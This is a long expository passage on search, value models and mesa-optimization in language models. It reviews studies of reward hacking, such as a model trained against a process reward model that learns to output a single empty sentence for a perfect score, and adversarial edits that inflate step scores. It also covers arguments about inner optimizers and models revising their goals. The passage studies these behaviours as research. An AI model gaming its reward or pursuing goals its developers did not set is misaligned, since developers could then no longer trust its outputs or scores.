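The optimization pressure is greater when developers train the language model on a value model's scores, because the language model can learn to write things it would rarely have written before. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward.

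With one reward model, Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see what had improved, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but this doesn't mean the reasoning improved, since accuracy hardly changed.

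With another reward model, from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single introductory sentence and no mathematics. This reward model identifies the first wrong step, and an answer with no mathematical claims has no wrong steps. This is an extreme case of the stalling that Lightman and colleagues saw when they collected their step labels.

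The experiment was a harsh test because the problems were far too hard for the language model, so it could rarely raise its score by solving them. The experiment still shows that a high score can come almost entirely from the value model's mistakes.

How a system combines step scores can also create weaknesses. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score. On 107 grade-school problems, they found 44 such edits when the overall score was the average of the step scores, with increases of up to 0.294, and only one when it was the lowest step score. Adding steps with good scores can raise the average but not the minimum. On harder problems, 19 edits raised the overall score even when it was the lowest step score, though by 0.02 at most.

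Fine-tuning the reward model on the failures already found reduced the share of new problems with such a failure from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to around 0.2. Shihab and Afrin warn against inferring too much from how many types of failure a developer has fixed. In a simulation, repairing 96% of the regions they searched left one failure that was 62% as severe as the worst original failure. Because search selects for high scores, it may find the remaining failure.

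### A proxy goal or a statistical effect?

The combined system can fairly be described as pursuing the wrong goal when it keeps raising its score after this has stopped helping, because its choices follow the score even when the score and success disagree. That doesn't mean the language model itself has a goal. In the example with the worthless top 5%, the result would be the same if the candidates were random numbers instead of a language model's answers. Aouad and colleagues likewise model the candidates as independent random draws, and conclude that reward optimization resembles choosing among such draws with noisy feedback.

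The disagreement is therefore about whether the language model does anything besides supply candidates. Replacing the value model is one way to test this. If the language model only supplies candidates, the system's characteristic mistakes should change as soon as the value model does. If it also pursues the old score, its candidates should still favor whatever the old value model overrated, even when a new value model chooses among them.

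In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) made this kind of replacement on 5,975 reasoning questions. They ran the same beam search with three small open language models and changed only the scorer, using either perplexity, which here measures how well the language model predicts its own text, or the *Math-Shepherd* process reward model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the beam width increased from 1 (no selection) to 4.

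| Language model | Scored by perplexity | Scored by process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral | −3.9 | +8.9 |

The drop for Llama could be chance, given how much its results varied between runs, but the difference between the scorers is clear. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that the choice of reward model affects both the course of a search and its result. One would expect this if the language model only supplied candidates, but it is weak evidence against goals in language models generally, because these models had not been trained to score highly with either scorer.

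Dalal and colleagues also estimate how many candidates a scorer can handle before search starts to hurt:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between right and wrong steps and $\sigma$ is the size of the scoring errors. If $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, the limit is about 8 candidates, and if it is three times $\sigma$, about 91. So a modest improvement in the value model allows much more search. The exact limit deserves less trust. It assumes that there is only one right step however many candidates the model writes, and it marks the point where the best-scored wrong step is expected to overtake the right one. Choosing by score could still be better than choosing at random beyond that point.

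If over-optimization comes only from selecting high-scoring candidates, a better value model should leave fewer errors to exploit, and a more capable language model should affect the result only through the candidates it writes. If the language model pursued the score itself, a more capable one should also be better at finding the remaining errors. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This favors the selection explanation, but the comparison covers only two sizes of model from 2022. Gao and colleagues thought those models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

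Neither test is conclusive. Different value models can share the same errors. Every edit that raised the average score from one of Shihab and Afrin's reward models also raised the score from another, though often by a tiny amount. If a system makes the same mistakes after its value model has changed, the new model may overrate the same things as the old one.

Training complicates the matter further because it changes the language model itself. The model that Tiwari and colleagues trained to write one empty sentence would presumably keep writing it without the reward model, whether it had learned a habit or a goal. The difference would show if the model found out, without further training, that a new scorer rewarded something else. It would change its output if it was pursuing high scores, but keep writing the same sentence if it had only learned a habit.

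## Does outside search make an inner optimizer more or less likely?

When an outside program picks the best of several candidate steps, the program does the optimizing, and the language model may only supply candidates. But the model could also learn to search internally, guided by its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard argument for how training could produce such a model, called a mesa-optimizer. They argued that search works better than stored rules on varied tasks, and that training tends to favor compact models, which can use search to produce complicated behavior. Training may therefore produce a model that searches, and the model's objective may differ from the one the developers used in training.

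Hubinger and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as a theory about systems more advanced than any that existed then. They also suggested that hard-coding a search procedure, such as tree search, would reduce the benefit of search inside the model. If developers then train the model on what the search finds, that benefit could increase instead.

### Search and varied tasks

Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of optimization, wherever it happens. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training can use these bits to tune a set of rules, or to build a model that does some optimizing of its own on each problem.

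Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. Building a model that can apply $x$ bits of search to any situation costs $f(x)$ of them, and the rest go into rules, which training has to divide among all $N$ situations. The optimization available in each situation is then

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $P = 1{,}000$ and each bit of search ability takes 50 bits to build, up to a maximum of 20 bits of ability. With 10 kinds of situation, a model made entirely of rules has 100 bits for each, while a model that only searches has 20. With 1,000 kinds, the rules provide 1 bit each and search still provides 20. Another bit of search ability is worth building whenever it takes fewer than $N$ bits, so search is the better choice here once $N$ exceeds 50.

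This calculation assumes that nothing learned for one situation helps in another. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the online version of this argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, pointed out that GPT-2 did well on many tasks with a single policy, predicting text. If rules carry over between tasks, training doesn't have to divide its effort $N$ ways, and the case for search is weaker. Language models are trained on data with this kind of shared structure, so the variety of that data makes the pressure on them to search look greater than it is.

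### The dispute over AlphaZero

Hubinger and colleagues cited chess, Go and shogi as evidence that rules alone don't scale, since the best programs for these games used hard-coded tree search. They added that a network trained to play chess well without hard-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that search generalizes well only if the searcher can tell what its options are, what each would lead to, and how good the result would be. AlphaZero has a perfect simulator of the game, so it doesn't have to learn what its moves do. Developers did not use AlphaZero's method for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, and most of the optimization there seemed to happen during training. Shah also expected AlphaZero's network to play very well without tree search, and to keep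 improving if it were larger and had more computation.

Hubinger replied that the network alone was strong but not superhuman. He suspected that it already did some internal search and would have to do more to match the full program. Shah thought that, if so, a larger network trained the same way would probably stop searching, because it would have room for enough heuristics.

Another commenter proposed a game in which heuristics seem useless. Players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string, and after each turn the game scrambles the string with SHA-256, a function designed to have no usable patterns. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides the winner. The game starts from a random string, and the obvious way to play well is to try all 1,024 possible sequences. Shah accepted that some tasks might be like this and limited the claim to "realistic" ones, but did not define "realistic".

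Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without external search, although it may search internally. This supports Shah's prediction about how far a network can get without external search. AlphaZero's much higher rating with tree search fits another of Shah's predictions, that the best agent at any level of computing power would combine learned heuristics with a small hard-coded search.

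By 2021 Hubinger agreed that a system can succeed at a complicated game without much search. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he guessed that OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics. He doubted that the network contained a coherent objective, even though its behavior was clearly directed at winning the game.

### Compact models and fast models

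According to the argument from compactness, training that strongly favors short descriptions might produce a general maze solver even if the training data contain only one maze. A general procedure for finding a path is shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, and it works on any maze.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect, favoring stored heuristics over search. A search procedure is much smaller than a table of correct moves, but it is slower to use because it has to generate and compare options. The researchers also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

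A language model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, which leaves little room for a long search. Written reasoning loosens this limit because the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. Hubinger and colleagues argued that the ability to save and recall information would make mesa-optimization more likely. By their reasoning, a model that thinks at length before answering is more likely to be a mesa-optimizer than one that answers at once.

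It is less clear that a *useful* search procedure is compact. A commenter objected that a search that starts with no knowledge may be short, but a practical one has to include a lot of knowledge about its subject. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections are one-way and never form a loop, so a good program takes advantage of that. The reply conceded that the difficulty of building a searcher varies with the environment, and kept only the weaker claim that this difficulty varies less than the amount of optimization needed.

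Hubinger said on AXRP that he didn't know how simple search is in the terms that matter for a real neural network, but he guessed that a network with enough layers could carry out a basic search without much difficulty. Training might still never produce such a network, because it improves networks through small adjustments, and half of a search algorithm may be no better than none.

### An objective of its own

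If training does produce a model that searches, it will have selected that model for its outputs, so any objective that led to the same outputs would have done equally well. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a lamp that turns on ten seconds after a button is pressed and can't be turned on any other way. If the reward is for light, a model whose objective is to press the button will behave identically to one whose objective is to light the lamp.

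Training may even favor the wrong objective because pursuing it takes less computation. People care directly about food and about avoiding pain. If they cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A model with a convenient substitute objective can likewise spend its computation on better plans instead of on working out what matters. A time penalty therefore makes a substitute objective more likely if a mesa-optimizer forms, though it also makes a mesa-optimizer less likely to form.

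Shah's objection to this step was that a capable model may not divide neatly into an objective and a search procedure. People don't seem to have one fixed objective. Someone might want a family, then decide that a life of public service would be more fulfilling. A model could similarly be competent in unfamiliar situations without any single objective that explains what it does there. Shah argued only that the theory would then describe the model badly, not that the model would be safer. Even a very capable model of this kind might also have a low MEG for every simple utility function.

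An external value model avoids part of the problem. If developers train one component to predict reward and write the search themselves, they know where the objective is and can train it directly. Training penalizes the value model for every bad prediction, even one that would have led to the right choice, whereas an inaccurate objective hidden inside a policy survives as long as it happens to produce good behavior. As Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, however, the training data still don't determine what the value model will predict in new kinds of situations. Search exploits the same weakness when it finds overrated answers.

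### Hard-coded search as a substitute

Hubinger and colleagues give a short reason for expecting outside search to reduce inner search. The more optimization the hard-coded part does, the less the learned part needs to do. Their own formula doesn't quite support this. If the outside search contributes $h$ bits in each situation, the total becomes

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x + h,$$

and the best value of $x$ is the same as before. A training process that wants as much optimization as possible will build just as much search into the model and add the outside search on top.

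The argument requires a level of performance beyond which improvement earns no extra reward. If reaching that level takes 20 bits and the outside search supplies 15, the model only has to supply 5. A penalty on long reasoning would also help, because it would apply to the model's own search but not to the same work done by the outside program.

The search also has to run during training to affect whether the model develops an inner optimizer. SayCan combined its success estimates with a language model that was already trained, so they couldn't have changed the model's internals.

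Finally, the outside program has to do the kind of search the task requires. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns how the game works and uses tree search to look for positions its value network rates highly. He said one of MuZero's networks might still develop its own search if the hard-coded search was the wrong kind for the problem. A loop that compares two steps at a time, like KARL's, does no long-range planning, for example. If the task needs planning, either the language model has to write steps that already take the future into account, or the value model has to predict which steps will lead to success.

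An inner optimizer could therefore also form in the value model. Sometimes the easiest way to predict success ten steps ahead is to work through those ten steps. The value model that Mendes and Ritter trained already does a little of this, since it writes out an imagined action and its result before giving a score. Hard-coding the search around a value model could put less pressure on the language model to plan and more on the value model.

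### Hard-coded search as a teacher

Developers often use the results of a search as training data. AlphaZero trains its policy network to predict the moves that its tree search favors. With a language model, developers can sample many answers, keep those that a reward model scores highly, and train the language model to write similar ones. The search then no longer reduces the training pressure on the model to find good answers itself, because training compares the model's unaided output with what the search achieved. As the model improves, a search that uses it finds even better answers, which continue to give the model more to learn.

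The answer therefore depends most on whose output training scores. If training scores the choice made by the model and the search together, a strong search can leave the model with little to do. But if the model is scored on matching the search, a stronger search makes the task harder.

A model can sometimes match the results of a search without searching itself, though. If the training data contain only the final choices, the model can learn to go directly from problem to answer, as expected when the problems are similar to each other and the model is large. Inner search becomes more likely when the problems are too varied for such shortcuts and the model has enough layers, or enough room for written reasoning, to compare options itself.

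The data can also include the search itself, with its scores, dead ends and changes of direction. A model that learns to predict this text learns to write out a search, so it doesn't have to discover the procedure through small adjustments. This removes much of the difficulty of reaching the procedure through training. In the formula, good examples lower $f(x)$, the difficulty of building a model that searches. The model also learns to write the scores, so it picks up a rough copy of the value model's standards, including whatever it scores too highly.

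### Direct and amortized optimization in more detail

Teaching a model the results of a search is a case of the distinction that Beren Millidge draws in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. For a situation $x$, a set of available actions $A$ and a loss $L$, the direct optimizer computes

$$a_{\text{direct}}(x) = \arg\min_{a \in A} L(x,a).$$

An amortized optimizer does its minimizing beforehand, over the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$, using a data set $D$ of situations and good actions:

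$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\big[\ell\big(a, f_\phi(x)\big)\big], \qquad a_{\text{amortized}}(x) = f_{\hat\phi}(x).$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the function's output is from the action in the data. (This notation follows a suggestion in the comments, since the post's own formulas describe a problem in statistics.)

With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer would find the best action, while the amortized one would perfectly predict what kind of action its data set would contain, which may not be the best. Millidge's example is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. A perfect model of the internet in 2022 would produce the textbook that people in 2022 might have imagined.

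This is why Millidge expects direct optimizers to depart further from their past behavior as computing power grows. With more time, a tree search looks deeper and may find a move unlike any it has made before, limited only by the time available and how fast the tree grows. An amortized optimizer uses extra computation to fit the same data more closely, so its behavior should stay near the data and improve predictably. Millidge argues that if the data contain little that is unsafe, a better fit should even make the system safer, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly. The safety of a powerful direct optimizer depends almost entirely on whether its objective is right.

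Millidge nevertheless expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortized optimization. Direct search is too slow on its own when there are many possible actions, when chance plays a large role or when important facts are hidden. People also seem to combine the two methods, acting out of habit in familiar situations and planning when something is new and important. Millidge notes that people can switch between them as needed, while programs usually combine them in a fixed way.

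A language model with a value model and a search loop is such a hybrid, and its amortized part limits how much the direct part can shift the output. Choosing the best of 1,000 complete answers can make any particular answer at most 1,000 times as likely. Selecting at every step allows a larger shift. With four candidates at each of 20 steps, the program examines only 80 candidates but can make a particular sequence up to $4^{20}$ (about a trillion) times as likely. Training the model on the selected answers loosens the limit further, because the next round of search starts from a policy already shifted toward them.

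Several commenters disputed the idea that amortized systems are inherently safer. One wrote that anything can be described as modeling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't make a system safe. Another considered what happens when developers use extra computation to generate the training data. If a direct optimizer would find an unwanted solution and that solution gets into the data, the amortized model will learn to produce it. Removing all such solutions from the data could be as hard as keeping the search from finding them. Millidge's reassurance therefore applies much better to a model trained on human writing than to one trained on the output of a search.

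People also disagreed about whether direct optimizers could form inside a network. Millidge thought that powerful ones would have difficulty fitting into a single pass through a language model's layers, which has a fixed length and no loops, but that one could form across many passes, with the generated text carrying information between them. A commenter replied that nobody knows what kind of architecture a direct optimizer needs. Another thought that a model which imitates goal-directed people so well probably does something close to search. The reply was that heuristics learned at such a scale might produce the same behavior.

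Millidge also said in the comments that planning far ahead is harder than many people assume, because small errors in a prediction grow quickly. Practical systems therefore plan, act, look at the result and plan again. By this reasoning, more computation should help a direct optimizer much less in the open world than in chess.

### Imitation or planning

A system's safety may depend on where its abilities come from. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that when a language model writes something skillful, it does so mainly because a person would write something similar in that situation. He expects language models to be overtaken eventually by a different kind of AI, which he describes as model-based reinforcement learning. It would take an action because the action was part of a plan, and it would favor that plan because of the rewards it had received. Byrnes thinks that, in terms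 of safety, this kind of AI has more in common with MuZero than with language models.

To illustrate how much of a language model's ability comes from imitation, Byrnes guesses the probability that a model writes a correct proof of some difficult theorem. It might be $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By these guesses, learning to predict text contributes about 156 bits and all later training about 8.

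On the same scale, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds at most 10 bits. By this measure, a language model with modest search around it is still mainly an imitator. Selection at each of 20 steps could add up to 40 bits, and repeated training on the results could add more. Byrnes gave these figures in 2025 as a rough guess and warned that they might not hold as reinforcement learning grew. He thinks current models mostly behave well because they imitate people who do, so he would expect a system that relied less on imitation to be more dangerous.

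MuZero and the AI that Byrnes expects both evaluate plans with a learned value function instead of the reward itself. The two can differ for a plan unlike anything in the training data. If the system keeps learning, the actual reward will correct the value function soon after the system carries out the plan. In Byrnes's view, mistakes therefore matter mainly when the system can't undo an action, or when it avoids the experience that would correct it, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug. Many language-model systems lack even this protection because their value models stop learning before deployment, so they can keep making the same mistake.

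Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that developers could move gradually from language models to something like MuZero, probably by using a language model as one of its parts. He agreed that the two could differ a lot in safety, but expected methods such as training on human feedback and interpretability to work on both. A language model joined to a value model and a search program is partway between them. It is closer to MuZero the more its behavior comes from selection by the value model and search, rather than from the text it learned to predict.

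### Reward as a target

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a system trained on reward need not want reward. During training, reward changes a network so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did before the reward arrived. A network rewarded for eating pizza, for example, may come to like pizza rather than the reward signal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

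In 2023 Turner added a note that the post concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, describes a disagreement about how much this restriction leaves out. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, while Turner thought the conditions for this were too narrow to apply to powerful future systems.

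Explicit planning weakens Turner's argument. A program that predicts the reward from each plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction is choosing by predicted reward, whatever training did to a policy. Even so, it may not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Suppose its value model learned from cases in which the reward always came with a completed task. When the program first has to choose between the two, the value model might score either one higher. The program pursues whatever the value model learned to predict, which could be the reward signal, the completed task, or something that usually accompanies both.

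Turner's point still applies to the language model inside the loop. If PPO trained it, the model may have learned only habits that earned reward during training, even though the program around it explicitly maximizes a score.

### Coherence and goals

Another common argument for expecting goals is based on rationality. Theorems show that an agent whose preferences meet basic consistency conditions will choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. An agent that violates these conditions can accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it seems to follow that it would pursue a goal.

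Shah has argued that this doesn't follow. If a utility function can depend on everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, then every possible behavior maximizes one. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to a history full of twitching and 0 to any other. The theorems therefore rule out no behavior on their own. To conclude that an AI will be goal-directed in the ordinary sense, one has to assume something more about its utility function, such as that it depends only on the state of the world at some later time. MacDermott and colleagues excluded utility functions defined over a system's own actions for the same reason.

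Byrnes thinks the usual argument that a superintelligent AI would behave as a utility maximizer assumes from the start that the AI cares only about future outcomes. People also care about what happens along the way, such as whether they are being a good friend, and can apply all their intelligence to that.

A value model that predicts success scores an outcome, such as a correct answer, which supplies the assumption that Shah found missing. The combined system is directed toward this outcome because its developers built it that way, so the argument doesn't depend on rationality.

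### From habit to deliberate thought

A language model could also become more goal-directed through its own reasoning. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Seth Herd draws on psychology's distinction between habitual behavior, which repeats what has worked, and goal-directed behavior, which considers what an action will lead to. Herd thinks that what people call a language model's values are habits. A model that reasons about its goals moves from habitual to goal-directed behavior, and in people and animals this change can alter behavior dramatically.

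Herd once hoped that developers could give the language model hardly any goals and use the prompts and software around it to make the whole system pursue whatever its users asked for. He now thinks this separation is unlikely to last, because developers train the models themselves to complete long tasks. This training teaches a model to stick to a goal until the task is over, but the goals vary from task to task, so the training does not determine what the model would pursue if it chose for itself.

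A model working on a long task often has to track the purpose of each step. For example, it might sort product reviews to judge whether they are real, so that it can recommend a product. Herd worries that the same useful habit could lead it to the question of why it should follow the user's request at all. Its training gives no precise answer. It might conclude that following instructions is simply its goal, or it might interpret "helpful" or "harmless" in a way nobody intended. In September 2025 Herd could find no experiment that tested this directly. The closest, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, looked at whether models move sensibly from a smaller goal back to the larger one it serves.

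An outside search program can't revise its objective in this way. It ranks steps by the value model's score until someone changes the code or retrains the value model. When the language model searches within its own reasoning, the standard for a good result is part of that reasoning too, and the model can revise that standard while it works.

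## Training search and values into the model

Developers can teach a language model to search within its own reasoning by training it on written records of searches, training it on the answers that a search found, or rewarding it for correct answers without specifying how to reach them. All three methods can reduce the need for an outside search program, but they differ in how much information they give the model about what to search for.

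### Written records of search

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) took the most literal approach. They trained a language model from scratch on records of searches, each written out as one long string that included the wrong turns. The searches were for solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 5 and 9 and the target is 23, a simple solver might start with 5 × 2 = 10, find that neither 10 + 9 nor 10 × 9 gives 23, go back to the start, try 9 × 2 = 18, and finish with 18 + 5 = 23. The model trained on these records was 25% more accurate than models trained only on the shortest route to each solution.

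A model trained only on solutions must name the right first operation without testing it, while one trained on whole searches can write down a guess, work out where it leads and abandon it. Training on search records helped even though only 57% of the 500,000 records ended in a correct solution, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

The solvers failed so often partly because search takes up a lot of text. Trying 5 options at each of 4 steps gives 625 complete paths, and a language model can only process a limited amount of text at once. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Gandhi and colleagues therefore used solvers that follow rules of thumb, which write shorter records but solve fewer problems than exhaustive search.

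Countdown needs hardly any learned values, because the question gives the target number and a result can be checked by comparing it with that target. In chess, a search usually has to stop long before the game ends, so the model also has to judge unfinished positions.

### Search trees in a chess model

Schultz and colleagues, whose chess model became stronger with an outside tree search, also trained a version to search on its own. They built trees up to three levels deep, using the chess engine Stockfish to score the positions and following the five best moves from each. They wrote each tree out as text, following one line of play to its end before going back for the next. The prompt sets the tree's depth and width. They fine-tuned the model on a mix of 40% search data and 60% earlier training data, in which the model scores the moves in a position without looking ahead.

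The trees follow minimax, the standard rule for two-player games, which values a move by the player's position after the opponent's best reply. In an invented example, the model first gives move A a 0.62 chance of winning and move B 0.55, then writes out two replies to each. The replies to A leave it with chances of 0.60 and 0.20, and the replies to B leave it with 0.58 and 0.50. A good opponent will choose the reply that leaves the model with the lower chance, so A is worth 0.20 and B 0.50, and the model plays B. In one of the paper's examples, the model's first estimates favored a move to d6. It then looked one step further along its three best candidates and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

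On 5,980 positions from existing games, the model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, which shows that it follows the procedure reliably but doesn't show that its scores are right. It also played better with larger trees, in tests of trees up to four moves wide and two levels deep. This suggests that the tree affects the final move, but writing a longer text also gives the model more computation, which could explain the improvement.

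The search favored moves leading to positions that Stockfish would rate highly. Until a game is almost won, this is nearly the same as trying to win. In winning positions, however, the model sometimes moved its pieces around aimlessly, so Schultz and colleagues stopped each test game once one side had an advantage worth twelve pawns. They attribute the aimless moves to training data that did not include the quickest wins. Their formula converts a twelve-pawn advantage to a 98.8% chance of winning. The model gives its scores in 64 bands, and if these are equally wide, everything above 98.4% gets the same top score. Once several moves are in that band, their scores give the search no basis for preferring one that leads to checkmate.

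### Is the chess model a mesa-optimizer?

While the chess model writes a search tree, it seems to fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires a search guided by an objective inside the model. It lists moves, scores each one and plays the move with the best score. No outside program ranks the moves, and the model learned both the procedure and the scores in training.

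The definition is about the algorithm the model runs, so a model that correctly carries out a search is searching, even if it is only predicting what the text of a search tree would look like. Schultz and colleagues compare the task to executing an algorithm step by step, much as a pupil does long division, and a pupil who does long division correctly is dividing, whatever the reason for doing it.

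A better objection is that the written tree might not affect the model's choice. The model could choose a move immediately and then write scores to match. An experimenter could test this by changing one of the written scores halfway through and checking whether the final move changes. The switch to the capture on g6 suggests that the written search does affect the choice, but it is one selected example.

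Even if the model passes this test, it is a mild case of what Hubinger and colleagues worried about, which was that training might produce an unintended search guided by an objective the developers hadn't chosen. Here the developers chose both the search and the objective, and the model searches only when prompted to. If the prompt sets the search depth to zero, the model just scores the available moves.

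The objective is also harder to change than in a hand-written chess program, because the language model has no test for a win that a programmer could edit. If the rules changed, its search would keep using scores learned under the old rules. The model therefore combines direct optimization over moves with an amortized estimate of what is good.

### Training on the answers a search found

In *expert iteration*, developers train a model on answers found by search, then use the improved model in the next search. In the simplest version for language models, *rejection sampling*, they sample many answers to each question, discard the wrong ones and train the model on the rest.

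Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. If it learns to imitate the correct answers perfectly, its new policy is the old one with the wrong answers removed, and the KL divergence between the two is

$$\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 2.3 nats. An outside program that sampled until it found a correct answer would produce the same results but need ten attempts on average. After training, the model needs one, at least on questions like those it trained on.

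Rejection sampling preserves the ratio of sound solutions to lucky guesses among the correct answers. If the model wrote nine sound solutions for every lucky guess before training, it will still do so afterward. An outside search that checked only final answers would also accept the lucky guesses, but training teaches the model to produce them.

The AI company DeepSeek used rejection sampling as one stage in training its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and also trained smaller models on text from the large one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the smaller models reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same models. Behaviors such as checking work can therefore pass from one model to another through text alone, much as the Countdown model learned backtracking from its solvers.

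### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

DeepSeek first developed the large model's reasoning by taking a model that had only learned to predict text and training it by reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked examples. This model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, regardless of how it reasoned.

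The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. If 4 of the 16 are correct and each correct answer earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

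GRPO replaces PPO's value network with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. This average estimates the value of only one state, the question before any answer, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, writes "wait", finds the mistake and finishes correctly, training reinforces the whole answer, including the mistake. A process reward model that scores steps for correctness would have given the wrong step a low score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that step-by-step rewards would have prevented self-correction from emerging. That is plausible if each step is scored strictly for correctness, but less plausible if steps are scored by how likely they are to lead to success, since going back to fix an error would then also be rewarded.

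Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, so adding a selection step outside the model still helped.

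To estimate roughly how much selection the training replaced, suppose the original model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem. With a perfect checker and nine attempts at each, it would solve $1 - 0.844^9 = 78\%$ of them. In reality some problems are much harder than others, so the model would need more attempts to reach 78%, and it might not solve the hardest problems with any number of attempts.

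The model's written reasoning resembles a search more than a single pass through the network does, but only loosely, because it has no fixed list of options and usually no numerical scores. The standard for a good result comes largely from the question, which may, for example, give an equation that the answer must satisfy. To abandon an approach at the right time, the model presumably also needs some estimate of how well the approach is working. If so, outcome training has produced something like a value function without a separate value network, though only the network's activations could show whether such an estimate exists.

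### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores and tree search

DeepSeek had tried both a process reward model and tree search early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, gives the company's reasons for dropping them. For general reasoning, it was hard to define a single step and to judge whether it was correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the judge to keep up would have complicated the whole process.

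Monte Carlo tree search was meant to work as a form of expert iteration, which depended on a value model to guide the choice of tokens. The value model proved hard to train, so the cycle of search and training never produced steady improvement. Tree search could still work for text, since these were only one company's early attempts, and it does help in some of the puzzles and games that Feng and colleagues tested.

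DeepSeek avoided using learned models to judge final answers to reasoning problems for the same reasons it avoided step scores. Instead, it checked mathematics with fixed rules and code with test cases. The average of 16 checked answers is a noisy estimate of the model's chance of success, typically off by about 11 percentage points if the true chance is 25%. But these errors are random and tend to cancel out over thousands of questions, whereas training would reinforce a learned judge's consistent mistakes.

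DeepSeek used learned scores again in the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, which covered ordinary requests with no answer to check. It trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety on 106,000 labeled prompts. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of this stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that DeepSeek could do without process reward models because its tasks were checkable, and that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for tasks like creative writing.

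### Trees and value estimates in later systems

*DeepSearch* (2025) describes a way to use tree search during training. As the model learns from problems with checkable answers, a Monte Carlo tree search explores many partial solutions and gives each a value, which it updates from the outcomes further down the tree. The system uses these values as advantages, so different steps in the same answer can get different amounts of credit. It also chooses where to search next by comparing unfinished solutions across the whole tree, instead of starting from the root each time. The tree mainly supplies better training data and finer feedback, and the finished model can run without it.

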